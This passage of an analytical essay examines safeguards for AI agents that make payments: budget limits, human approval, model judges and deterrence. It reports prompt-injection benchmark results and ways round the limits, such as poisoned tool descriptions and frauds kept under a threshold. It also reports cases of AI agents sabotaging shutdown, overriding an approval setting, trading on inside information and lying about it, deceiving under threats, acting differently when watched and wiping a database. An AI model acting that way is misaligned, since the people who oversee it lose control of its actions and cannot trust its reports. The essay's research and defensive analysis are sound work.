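Step 3 also has a weakness. The Provisioner reads only the user's request, so an injected invoice can't reach it, but it is a language model and can fail. If its output is invalid, the system retries once. If it fails again to extract explicit limits, the task goes ahead without them. If it fails again to choose a category, the system skips extracting explicit limits and uses the fallback category, which permits every available tool. This resembles the fault Tallam described, in which software treated a missing restriction as general access.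 For an agent that moves money, a failed extraction ought to stop the task.

The Provisioner can also work correctly and find no limits to set, because its instructions tell it not to add restrictions that the request doesn't state. "Clear this week's invoices" contains no payee, amount or total, so AP-2 would be limited only by its list of tools, the rising thresholds and whatever its role forbids. The protection works best when instructions are precise, and busy people often write vague ones. The company would therefore be safer setting standing limits, such as the $20,000 a day, that apply whatever Marta types.

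### What the tests found

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other system-level defences, which are controls placed around a model without changing it. They used four benchmarks in which agents do simulated office and computing tasks and encounter text planted in files, messages or web pages to redirect them. The largest, DTap, covers 14 domains, including finance, and an automated attacker generated its attacks.

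The table gives results without a defence and then with RATION. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The other two columns give the share of users' tasks that the agent completed, with and without an attack.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
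| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION prevented strikingly little useful work. Tool Filter, a defence that restricts the agent to a few tools chosen at the start, was better than RATION at stopping attacks on DTap, cutting their success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. None of the 13 rival defences beat RATION on both attack success and task completion on any of the benchmarks.

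The near-zero figures deserve less weight than the DTap result. Without any defence, only 0.0% of the attacks on AgentDyn and 0.2% of those on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4. Du and colleagues therefore used the older GPT-4.1 on those two benchmarks. That is a fair way to compare defences, but two of the four benchmarks then show a large improvement on a problem that a better model had already mostly solved. On ASB, 43.2% of attacks still succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.4.

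On DTap, where the newer model was vulnerable, about one attack in six still succeeded. On the finance tasks, which are the closest to Marta's office, RATION cut attack success from 32.8% to 10.3% and raised task completion under attack from 70.4% to 82.6%. On medical tasks, it cut attack success only from 48.5% to 39.4%. A firm that processed hundreds of hostile invoices a year could not accept a 10% success rate unless something else limited the size of each loss.

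Du and colleagues also switched on the controls one group at a time on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks. This helps to show whether budgets or ordinary rules produced the results.

| Controls in force | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
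| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the three thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from limits on single actions, which Progent-style rules can also express. Explicit totals, the part closest to a real budget, more than halved attack success on AgentDyn but made only a modest difference on the telecom tasks. The thresholds learned from history had no effect on attacks in the telecom tasks. They helped on AgentDyn, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. So the tests support hard limits taken from the user's request much more strongly than they support the learned thresholds.

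Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could keep trying succeeded more often. All their successes came from altering tool descriptions, the text an agent reads to learn what each tool does. RATION assumes that nobody has tampered with these descriptions, and restoring the originals before each run stopped nearly all the attacks. In one case the agent looked up a customer's bill correctly but reported the wrong amount. The monitor checks tool calls, not whether the agent's answer is true.

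Nearly all of this concerns prompt injection, but the argument for budgets also covers agents that go wrong on their own. Du and colleagues tested such failures in two situations from another benchmark, Agent Meltdowns. In one, a web page the agent needed was missing. In the other, a service rejected the agent's requests because there had been too many. Some agents responded by probing parts of a site that nobody had asked them to visit.

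In the missing-page test, 10 of 12 undefended runs included unsafe behaviour, compared with 3 of 12 with the best rival and none with RATION. In the overloaded-service test, RATION reduced the number from 2 of 18 to none. These results are encouraging because no threat of punishment would help with an agent that is merely trying too hard. But with only 12 runs, a result of zero is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. The tests also measured task completion only in runs without errors, so they don't show how much useful work the agent did after something went wrong.

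### Harm that stays under the limit

A budget starts again with each new task or period. If AP-2 can pay out $20,000 a day and somebody notices a fraud after three days, the company can lose $60,000. If nobody notices for a year of 250 working days, it can lose $5 million. In general,

largest loss = B × (number of periods before detection)

This is the earlier exposure formula with the budget in place of the agent's speed. The company still needs Marta to read the log, but no longer within 96 seconds.

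Someone who knows the limit can also stay below it. One false invoice for $4,900 every week would use a small part of the weekly allowance and cost $254,800 in a year. RATION would be especially bad at catching this, because it counts within one task and each payment might be a separate task. A yearly limit for each supplier and a limit on payments to new suppliers would help. But somebody has to choose a number for each extra limit, which soon brings back the complexity that Li and colleagues hoped to avoid.

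Thresholds learned from past runs can also carry over past errors. If AP-2 had been paying some invoices twice for months before the company collected its records, double payments would count as normal. In the experiments, the past runs came from the benchmarks' own requests without attacks, which is a cleaner history than most firms have. A new agent has no history. Du and colleagues tried to fill this gap with invented requests. Security hardly changed, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

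Some harm happens all at once instead of building up in small amounts. RATION keeps its three quantities separate and doesn't estimate the damage of each call, so an email thanking a supplier and an email containing the whole supplier file both count as one write/execute call. Cheng and colleagues' formula would distinguish them if somebody had assigned the file a value. Du and colleagues acknowledge that particular uses may need further measures of risk, including limits that aren't simple sums and rules that connect several tools. They add that the monitor can check much less when a tool accepts free-form commands. If AP-2 could run any command on the payment server, a count of its commands would be a very poor measure of the damage.

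Risk budgets suit payments well because money comes in units, the tool call includes the amount, and a $4,900 loss is equally bad whichever day it happens. Confidential information is much harder to budget for because the first leak may do all the damage, so the only useful budget for an action like that is zero.

An effective budget will sometimes block legitimate payments too. Suppose AP-2 reaches its $20,000 limit one morning at the end of the month, with thirty genuine invoices left to pay. RATION's designers expect that, in everyday use, the system will ask the user what to do when an agent reaches a limit. Marta would then have to decide whether to raise the limit.

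## The case for human approval and model judgement

If Marta looks through the thirty invoices, she will probably pay them. She knows that the $20,000 limit is there to keep a thief from emptying the account, and that a busy month-end isn't a sign of theft. People consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, but a role or a budget doesn't give a program that ability. Some designers therefore want a person or another model to judge an agent's action just before it happens.

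The same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. AP-2 should pay the caterer if Marta requests it, but not if a stranger's email does. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automatic checks by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the authorization. It warns that users who keep getting false refusals may switch the check off or grant broader permissions. A rule that is too strict can therefore leave a company less safe than a looser one.

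*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) counts 22 test runs in which fixed rules raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, but the list of permitted recipients didn't reflect this. Another rule required agents to change strategy after more than three identical calls, in case they were stuck in a loop. It fired on an agent that was sensibly rereading a list of labels while adding to it, which someone who knew the rule's purpose would have allowed.

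Rules also permit actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gave examples in a response to NIST on agent security. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters that it is allowed to read. Each step is within the agent's permissions. An administrator could write a rule against either method, but only after thinking of it, and some judgements may be impossible to write as rules.

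### Single actions, whole plans and past decisions

The simplest design is a list of actions that need a person's consent. AP-2 pays ordinary invoices by itself but asks Marta before it pays more than $5,000 or pays a supplier that recently changed banks. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that needs no such list. It works out permissions from the wording of the task and asks the user only when the wording is unclear. It asked in 29 of 100 test tasks and blocked all 634 hostile tool calls.

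Marta could instead approve a whole plan. AP-2 would show her the month-end invoices, the amounts and the receiving accounts, and she would accept or change the list once. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a way to ask people less often. The guard then has to hold the agent to the plan, or Marta's approval won't limit what it does. *AC4A* (2026), by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman, turns a request or plan into formal permissions, which the user can edit before they take effect. If the agent later needs something extra, such as a credit note, the system refuses and displays the missing permission. That is safer than letting the agent improvise, but if the plan changes often, Marta will soon be answering repeated prompts again.

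A system can also learn from a user's earlier answers. If Marta has approved forty payments to the courier, it could stop requesting her approval for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems. One predicts a user's choices from a limited set of past decisions, and five others infer the rules from the user's request or the agent's situation. Two of the 21, including one of those five, update their rules from the user's choices but give the user no way to reverse the update.

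Marta's approval of forty payments doesn't show that she would approve a forty-first to a new account. If she approved the forty without reading them, the system will also learn to approve payments carelessly, and will do so faster than she could.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents. Most relied on frequent prompts to the user, and the usual alternative was a model that reviewed actions with little explanation or user control. The Claude chatbot sometimes mixed the two methods without telling the user. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it approved a draft itself. When asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

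### Alphabet's "Beyond Zero"

A model that reads the context can do more than allow or deny. Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, set out a design for large companies in which it can also ask for more evidence. Both work in security at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their system makes a decision about each action on each piece of data, for employees and agents alike:

1. Models prepare facts in advance, such as what each person is working on and how sensitive each document is. This keeps the check at the moment of access fast.
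2. Fixed policies, which they call the "floor", set a baseline for every request.
3. A reasoning engine, the "ceiling", compares the request with the person's job and recent behaviour. It returns allow, deny or challenge.
4. A challenge asks for something more, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval.
5. A slower review looks at the wider pattern of activity and can cut off some or all of the person's access.

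In one example, an agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. The person who prompted it works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently been opening files unrelated to that work. A policy requires a relevant work assignment for such documents, and he has none. He must confirm that he meant the agent to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it.

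A fixed policy triggers the challenge here. The models mainly supply the facts that the policy needs, so if they misread his job, the policy will consistently give the wrong answer. The written reason is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's "prescript", except that a model can now compare the reason with the document instead of only checking that a reason was entered.

Valente and Zalewski present this as a direction for the industry and give no error rates. Their design also sends its hardest cases back to people, so it depends on how well people answer.

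### Approval by habit

NIST warns that heavy reliance on human approval creates a "severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack in which a thief floods a victim with login confirmations until they accept one. When an agent asks too often, people learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The log then records approval from someone who did not consider the action, which undermines the accountability the prompt was meant to provide.

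Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, much as *Same Operation, Different Permission* would predict.

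In a more direct test, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that the model missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

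Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers weren't protecting their own code, so they might have taken less care than they would over their employer's bank account. Even so, moderate bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

People did better in a smaller study with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

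| How people controlled the assistant | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules that each person wrote in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person for approval, so every miss in the middle row was a person's decision. The people who wrote rules could have decided such cases in advance, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules referred to them.

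Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the person liked the idea. Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random, since later recruits all went to the rule-writing group. The study is stronger evidence that people postpone these decisions than that they make them badly.

### Four hundred approvals a day

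Suppose AP-2 proposes 400 actions a day and Marta spends 20 seconds on each (both figures illustrative):

400 × 20 seconds = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2 hours 13 minutes

This takes more than a quarter of an eight-hour day, and it would take longer if the company used the agent's full speed. At the earlier rate of 1,800 actions an hour, each hour of the agent's work would need ten hours of review. Anthropic argues that approving every action removes much of the benefit of having an agent, since the person might as well do the task themselves.

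Marta could finish sooner, in about 53 minutes, if she worked as fast as Yan's participants, who spent about eight seconds on each approval (142 seconds for 18). But they let through 40% of the actions that nobody had requested.

If she reviewed only the 20 riskiest actions, she could spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes. Something else would have to pick those 20, which is the strongest practical argument for a model judge. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

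### How often model judges are wrong

Auto mode is a useful case because both its maker and outsiders have tested it. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan.

Anthropic describes a system in which fixed rules first allow read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block or allow each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it, or the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have planted text.

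The classifier makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the second pass also raised the share wrongly approved from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true final rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

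The results also vary a great deal with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| Commands planted in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% |
| Outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests | Up to 81% |

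The 81% figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, by Zimo Ji and colleagues. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that 36.8% of the actions in that test fell outside the classifier's scope. File edits were a large part of the problem, because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project. The test deliberately used hard cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. But people often give ambiguous instructions, and they need a judge most when they do.

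Ambiguity is so damaging because a classifier can mistake an unclear request for consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it wrongly took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found a similar problem when it used models to judge agents' behaviour afterwards. The model agreed with human reviewers on 97% of the judgements about overstepping, but it could interpret the limits of a request more broadly than a person did.

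In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode's judge stops such attacks, because only 0.09% succeeded on average even with every permission check off.

If, for illustration, four of AP-2's 400 daily actions were harmful, and the error rates from Anthropic's own staff and the 52 real cases applied, the full classifier would wrongly refuse between one and two harmless actions a day. It would also let through about 170 harmful ones in a year of 250 working days. Where mistakes are expensive, the company might do better to use only the cautious first pass and send whatever it flagged to Marta. She would get about 37 requests a day, which would take her 12 minutes at 20 seconds each. One in ten would be harmful, compared with one in a hundred of all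 AP-2's actions, so she would have more reason to pay attention, though Yan's middle group shows that she might not.

### Judging effects instead of words

Some harm doesn't show in the text of a request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The outcome depends on a file that the command relies on. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changed and shows a model the results. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state.

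One study used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same wording. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| Judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading only the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
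| The same model, also shown the effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A stricter judge without the evidence mostly blocked more actions of every kind. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this benchmark, and they didn't test Caper against attackers who knew how it worked. The comparison within Caper is still convincing because both rows used the same model.

The lesson also applies to payments. "Pay the paper merchant $4,900" reads the same before and after a fraudster changes the merchant's bank details. The company can't send the money and then roll it back, but it could have the payment system prepare the transfer without sending it, then show the judge the receiving account and the date it last changed.

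### Fixed limits under a judge

A company that uses a model judge gives up some of the certainty that roles provide. An administrator can read UA and PA and work out what AP-1 may do, but nobody can list in advance what a model will approve. The model's answer may also change from one day to the next. Yan had a model classify ten difficult tools by what they could do, ten times each, and five got different action labels on different runs. A person who phrases a request cleverly may also get a different answer, and a judge built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

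Supporters reply that the judge doesn't have to be the last line of defence. It can be one more condition on top of the role (M) and the fixed conditions (C). If J is the set of requests that the judge approves, then:

allowed = M ∩ C ∩ J ⊆ M ∩ C

An attacker who fools the judge completely still gets no more than M ∩ C. Beyond Zero's floor works this way. Anthropic also has "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier is designed never to approve. If the classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs to one of these categories, hard denies are weaker than a limit in ordinary code.

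*Janus* (2026) tested a fixed limit as a check on a model that approved loans. The model followed the lending rule when its instructions included it, but without the rule it approved as many as six loans outside its mandate, three of them without any attack. The fixed check refused all six. In a further test, with a stand-in that approved everything, the check stopped every loan whose declared amount was too large but allowed several to be paid whose declarations understated the amount requested, so a fixed limit still depends on accurate declarations.

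The reply also means giving up part of the original argument. If the judge can only refuse, it can't help Marta with the thirty invoices, because the $20,000 limit blocks them whatever the judge decides. For the judge to help, the company would have to raise the fixed limit, say to $60,000, and rely on the judge for anything above $20,000. Legitimate invoices would then go out on time, but the company could lose three times as much in a day if the judge were fooled.

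A person could decide the payments in that band, since they would come up only on busy days. Anthropic similarly recommends that programmers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But even its fresh testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so an "approve" button is poor protection for $40,000. It would be better to require a step that Marta can't complete by habit, such as phoning the supplier and typing in the account number she hears.

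## Whether deterrence can reach an agent or only its owner

Marta has a reason to make that phone call even on a busy day, because she could lose her job if she approved $40,000 for a fraudster. AP-2 has no job to lose, and although the company can delete it, retrain it or replace it with a rival product, it isn't obvious that any of these would punish anybody. In experiments from 2026, many models behaved differently when their instructions mentioned a penalty, though often not in the way deterrence theory would predict. These results complicate Du and colleagues' assertion that real-world consequences don't deter agents.

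### What deterrence needs from its target

The condition g < p · s makes sense only for a certain kind of target. Four things have to be true of it:

1. It lasts long enough to receive the punishment.
2. It anticipates the punishment before it acts.
3. The punishment counts against the act when it chooses.
4. It believes that somebody will probably catch it.

Ruth meets all four. She will still be at her desk next month, she knows that fraud leads to dismissal, she needs the salary, and she has seen Marta read the log.

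It is hard even to say what the company would be punishing if it punished AP-2. The copy that paid the fraudster may have stopped running a minute later, when its task ended. The company can disable the account, but the same model under a new account will behave the same way, and it will have no record that the first account was disabled unless somebody writes that into its instructions. Retraining would change how later copies behave, though that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a clerk. An agent with a long-term memory and a reputation that carried over between jobs would come nearer to meeting the first condition.

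Anticipation is much easier. A language model can read "fraud leads to shutdown" and work out what that means.

The third condition is the doubtful one. Ruth wants her salary whether or not anyone mentions it, but Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, says an agent "has nothing to gain or lose". Text about a penalty can still change what a model does, probably because the model learned from human writing, in which people often avoid penalties. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), for example, agents playing sellers received instructions warning that they would lose their trade licence if they colluded. The licence existed only in the simulation, so losing it couldn't affect anything the agents had outside it.

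A researcher can try to distinguish deterrence from a reaction to wording by rephrasing the threat and keeping the stakes the same. An actor with something to lose should care about the size and likelihood of the loss, and much less about the phrasing.

There is some evidence that models have something to lose. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs. If a model acts to avoid shutdown, shutdown might count as a loss to it. But threatening shutdown wouldn't help an employer much, because such a model could resist shutdown instead of behaving well.

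On the fourth condition, AP-2 has never observed Marta reading the log. Its only information about monitoring comes from its instructions and whatever else it reads.

### Agents that read about fines

Experiments on whether deterrence can reach an agent go back to 2023, when Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and varied, among other things, the stated risk of getting caught. Under pressure from its manager, GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason for it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so newer work matters more.

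In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested Becker's condition fairly directly. They had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The instructions mentioned a state environmental rule on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the right environmental certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. They varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit, and ran each combination 25 times.

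The small fine was $2,400, the same as g, and came with an "unlikely" audit. Its break-even probability, g/s, is 100%, and p would have to exceed that to deter someone who cares only about money, which is impossible. The large fine was $7,200 and came with a "likely" audit. Its break-even probability is 33%.

The table shows how often seven of the twelve models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Rule is a command, no fine | Rule is a command, small fine | Rule is optional, large fine |
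|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |

Gemini's fall in compliance from 100% to 34% is roughly what the formula predicts for such a small fine. But the formula also predicts that Gemini would break the rule when there was no fine, and it never did. Mentioning a fine seems to have led Gemini to treat breaking the rule as an option it could pay for rather than as forbidden. Similarly, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that parents arrived late at daycare centres more often after the centres introduced a fine.

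When the fine rose to $7,200 and the rule was still a command, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. With the same fine and audit, but instructions that called the rule optional, compliance was 18%. The expected fine was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Under the commanded rule, five of the twelve models stayed at 100% compliance after the small fine appeared, so Okamoto and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that penalty information reduced compliance substantially in every model. With 25 runs per combination, a drop like DeepSeek's could also be due to chance.

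Other sentences in the instructions had large effects. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, news that a peer company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. With the same wording and fine, an employee's plea about an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or lower, including that of GPT-OSS and Qwen, which complied 100% of the time throughout the table.

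The company would have paid all these fines, not the agent, so a model that gave them weight was protecting its employer's money. That doesn't show that it feared anything for itself. A heavy fine on a company can still influence what its agent does if someone puts it in the instructions. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the figures out for models like Gemini and Gemma. They also found that 96% of violations came with an explanation that mentioned the rule, so a supervisor who read the explanations could have caught most of them.

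Wang's experiment offered agents a personal benefit. Twelve model configurations played a senior associate at an audit firm. Each estimated a balance, such as the allowance for customers' unpaid debts, and then faced an objection that contained no new evidence. The agents often yielded to superiors and colleagues, but they yielded less when the objection came with a career benefit, and they identified the offer as a threat to their independence. A larger g should make misconduct more tempting, but here it did the opposite. Wang doesn't try to explain this, but the models may have recognized a situation that auditing textbooks warn about.

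Penalties with a cost inside a game have done no better. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players decided how many tokens to contribute and could pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Whether the penalty was called a "punishment", a "fee" or a "deduction" didn't explain the drop.

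Threatening an agent with consequences for failure can also make it less honest. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6-Sol, on pairs of tasks that differed only in one added condition. The conditions were of four kinds: threats (for example, that the agent could be replaced if it missed a deadline), rewards, weak checks and conflicting goals. On tasks that involved tools, all four kinds increased deception in every model, although threats had the smallest effect in seven of the nine. Across all four kinds, GPT 5.6-Sol's deception rate on these tasks rose from 2.2% to 36.8%. A manager who tells AP-2 that she will replace it if payments go out late may therefore get false reports that they went out on time.

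### Why a warning about monitoring is a weak guarantee

The company could tell AP-2 that Marta reads everything it does. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), warning agents that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored generally made collusion only slightly less severe. In one condition, agents colluded significantly more after a warning that their reasoning would be monitored. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports a "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect", a systematic change in how models behave when the text mentions an observer, named after a similar effect in people who know they are being studied.

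Ordinary deterrence also depends on belief, since a dishonest clerk behaves better when she thinks someone is watching. Ruth believes it because she has seen Marta open the log for years, whereas AP-2 has only a sentence in its instructions. Other text could override that sentence, including text from an outsider. If all twenty copies of AP-2 read the same text, all twenty might change their behaviour at once.

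Tests can then give a false picture. Suppose AP-2 breaks a rule in 1% of cases when something in the text suggests monitoring and in 20% of cases when nothing does (illustrative figures). If one real case in ten lacks the cue, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

A test in which every case looked monitored would give 1%. Mallah warns that a capable agent might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, and recommends observing it covertly for long periods under realistic conditions.

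Employers face a version of this problem with staff who have privileged access, and some researchers want to extend the same safeguards to agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* calls the potential risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders, and says existing policies have yet to adapt. The comparison works well for the harm, since Ruth and AP-3 could both leak the supplier file, but less well for the remedies. An employer can threaten a human insider with prosecution, and colleagues may notice that he has started acting strangely. Mallah points out that an agent has no social presence for anyone to notice. Apollo Research's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't settle whether measures designed for employees would restrain an agent.

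Developers can instead apply penalties during training through reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes actions to make them more or less frequent. This changes the model itself, not just the text it reads. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found that such training in simulated markets sometimes produced "deterred agents". But agents that enforced a cartel could produce the same market outcomes, so it was impossible to tell from the outcomes alone what the agents had learned.

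Training for honesty does not require a threat. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, returned to the insider-trading scenario with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and varied the stated risk of detection. Agents working alone made the illegal trade in 35% of runs, and in 31% they also lied about it and kept up the lie under questioning. Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, cut the two figures to 24% and 16%. A further round of training cut persistent lying to 6%. The reduction in persistent lying also held when the stated risk of detection was low, which a warning about monitoring could not guarantee.

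### Deterring the owner

If threats work unevenly on agents, a regulator can instead threaten the owner, meaning the company that runs the agent, not the employee named in the registry. A company meets the four conditions fairly well because it lasts, can learn what the law requires, wants to avoid losing money and has some idea of its chances of getting caught.

It doesn't choose the harmful act, however. It chooses how much to spend on preventing such acts, so the condition has to change. Let c be the yearly cost of a precaution, Δq the reduction in the expected number of incidents per year, p the chance that an incident leads to a penalty, and s the size of the penalty. The threat makes the precaution worth buying when

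c < Δq · p · s

Suppose AP-3 might email the supplier file to a stranger. The company expects this once in five years without a filter on outgoing email and once in twenty years with one, so Δq = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The filter costs $30,000 a year and the penalty is $400,000 (all figures illustrative). If p is 0.9, the filter saves $54,000 a year in expected penalties, so the company buys it. If p is 0.3, it saves $18,000, so the company does not buy it. The break-even point is p = 0.5.

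Owners can also take easier precautions, such as removing a permission or lowering a budget, in an afternoon. Replit took a similar precaution when it separated its development and live databases after its agent wiped a customer's data. The company did not have to be fined first, since the incident was public and it had customers to keep.

### Who the law can reach

Mallah argues that legal exposure is the strongest incentive for organizations to adopt security practices, and wants state attorneys general to confirm that liability falls on developers, deployers and users, not on agents. Ohio's House Bill 469, which legislators were considering in March 2026, would deny AI systems legal personhood and put liability on developers, manufacturers and owners. It would also stop companies from escaping liability by placing an agent in a subsidiary with little money.

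California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company therefore couldn't argue in court that AP-3 had emailed the supplier file on its own initiative. A defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault, so the law doesn't make owners liable for everything their agents do.

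Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model, the provider of an agent built on it and the deployer of that agent can each have separate duties (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

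These duties probably wouldn't apply to the accounts-payable office. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. Otherwise the main law they list for it is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The high-risk duties also haven't started, because the EU's Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until they start, the expected fine under Article 26 is zero, however large the maximum. A company whose agent leaked individuals' details could still face a penalty under the GDPR.

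### Late discovery and doubtful attribution

The Australian Medicare portal case of 2026 shows how slowly an incident can come to light. An agent gained access to the portal in June, its developer discovered this in August, and the government received a report in September. The discovery came at least 32 days after the access (30 June to 1 August), and the report at least 63 days after it (30 June to 1 September).

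An agent taking 1,800 actions an hour could complete almost 1.4 million in 32 days. A company that kept its logs for only 30 days (an illustrative figure) would have deleted the earliest entries by then.

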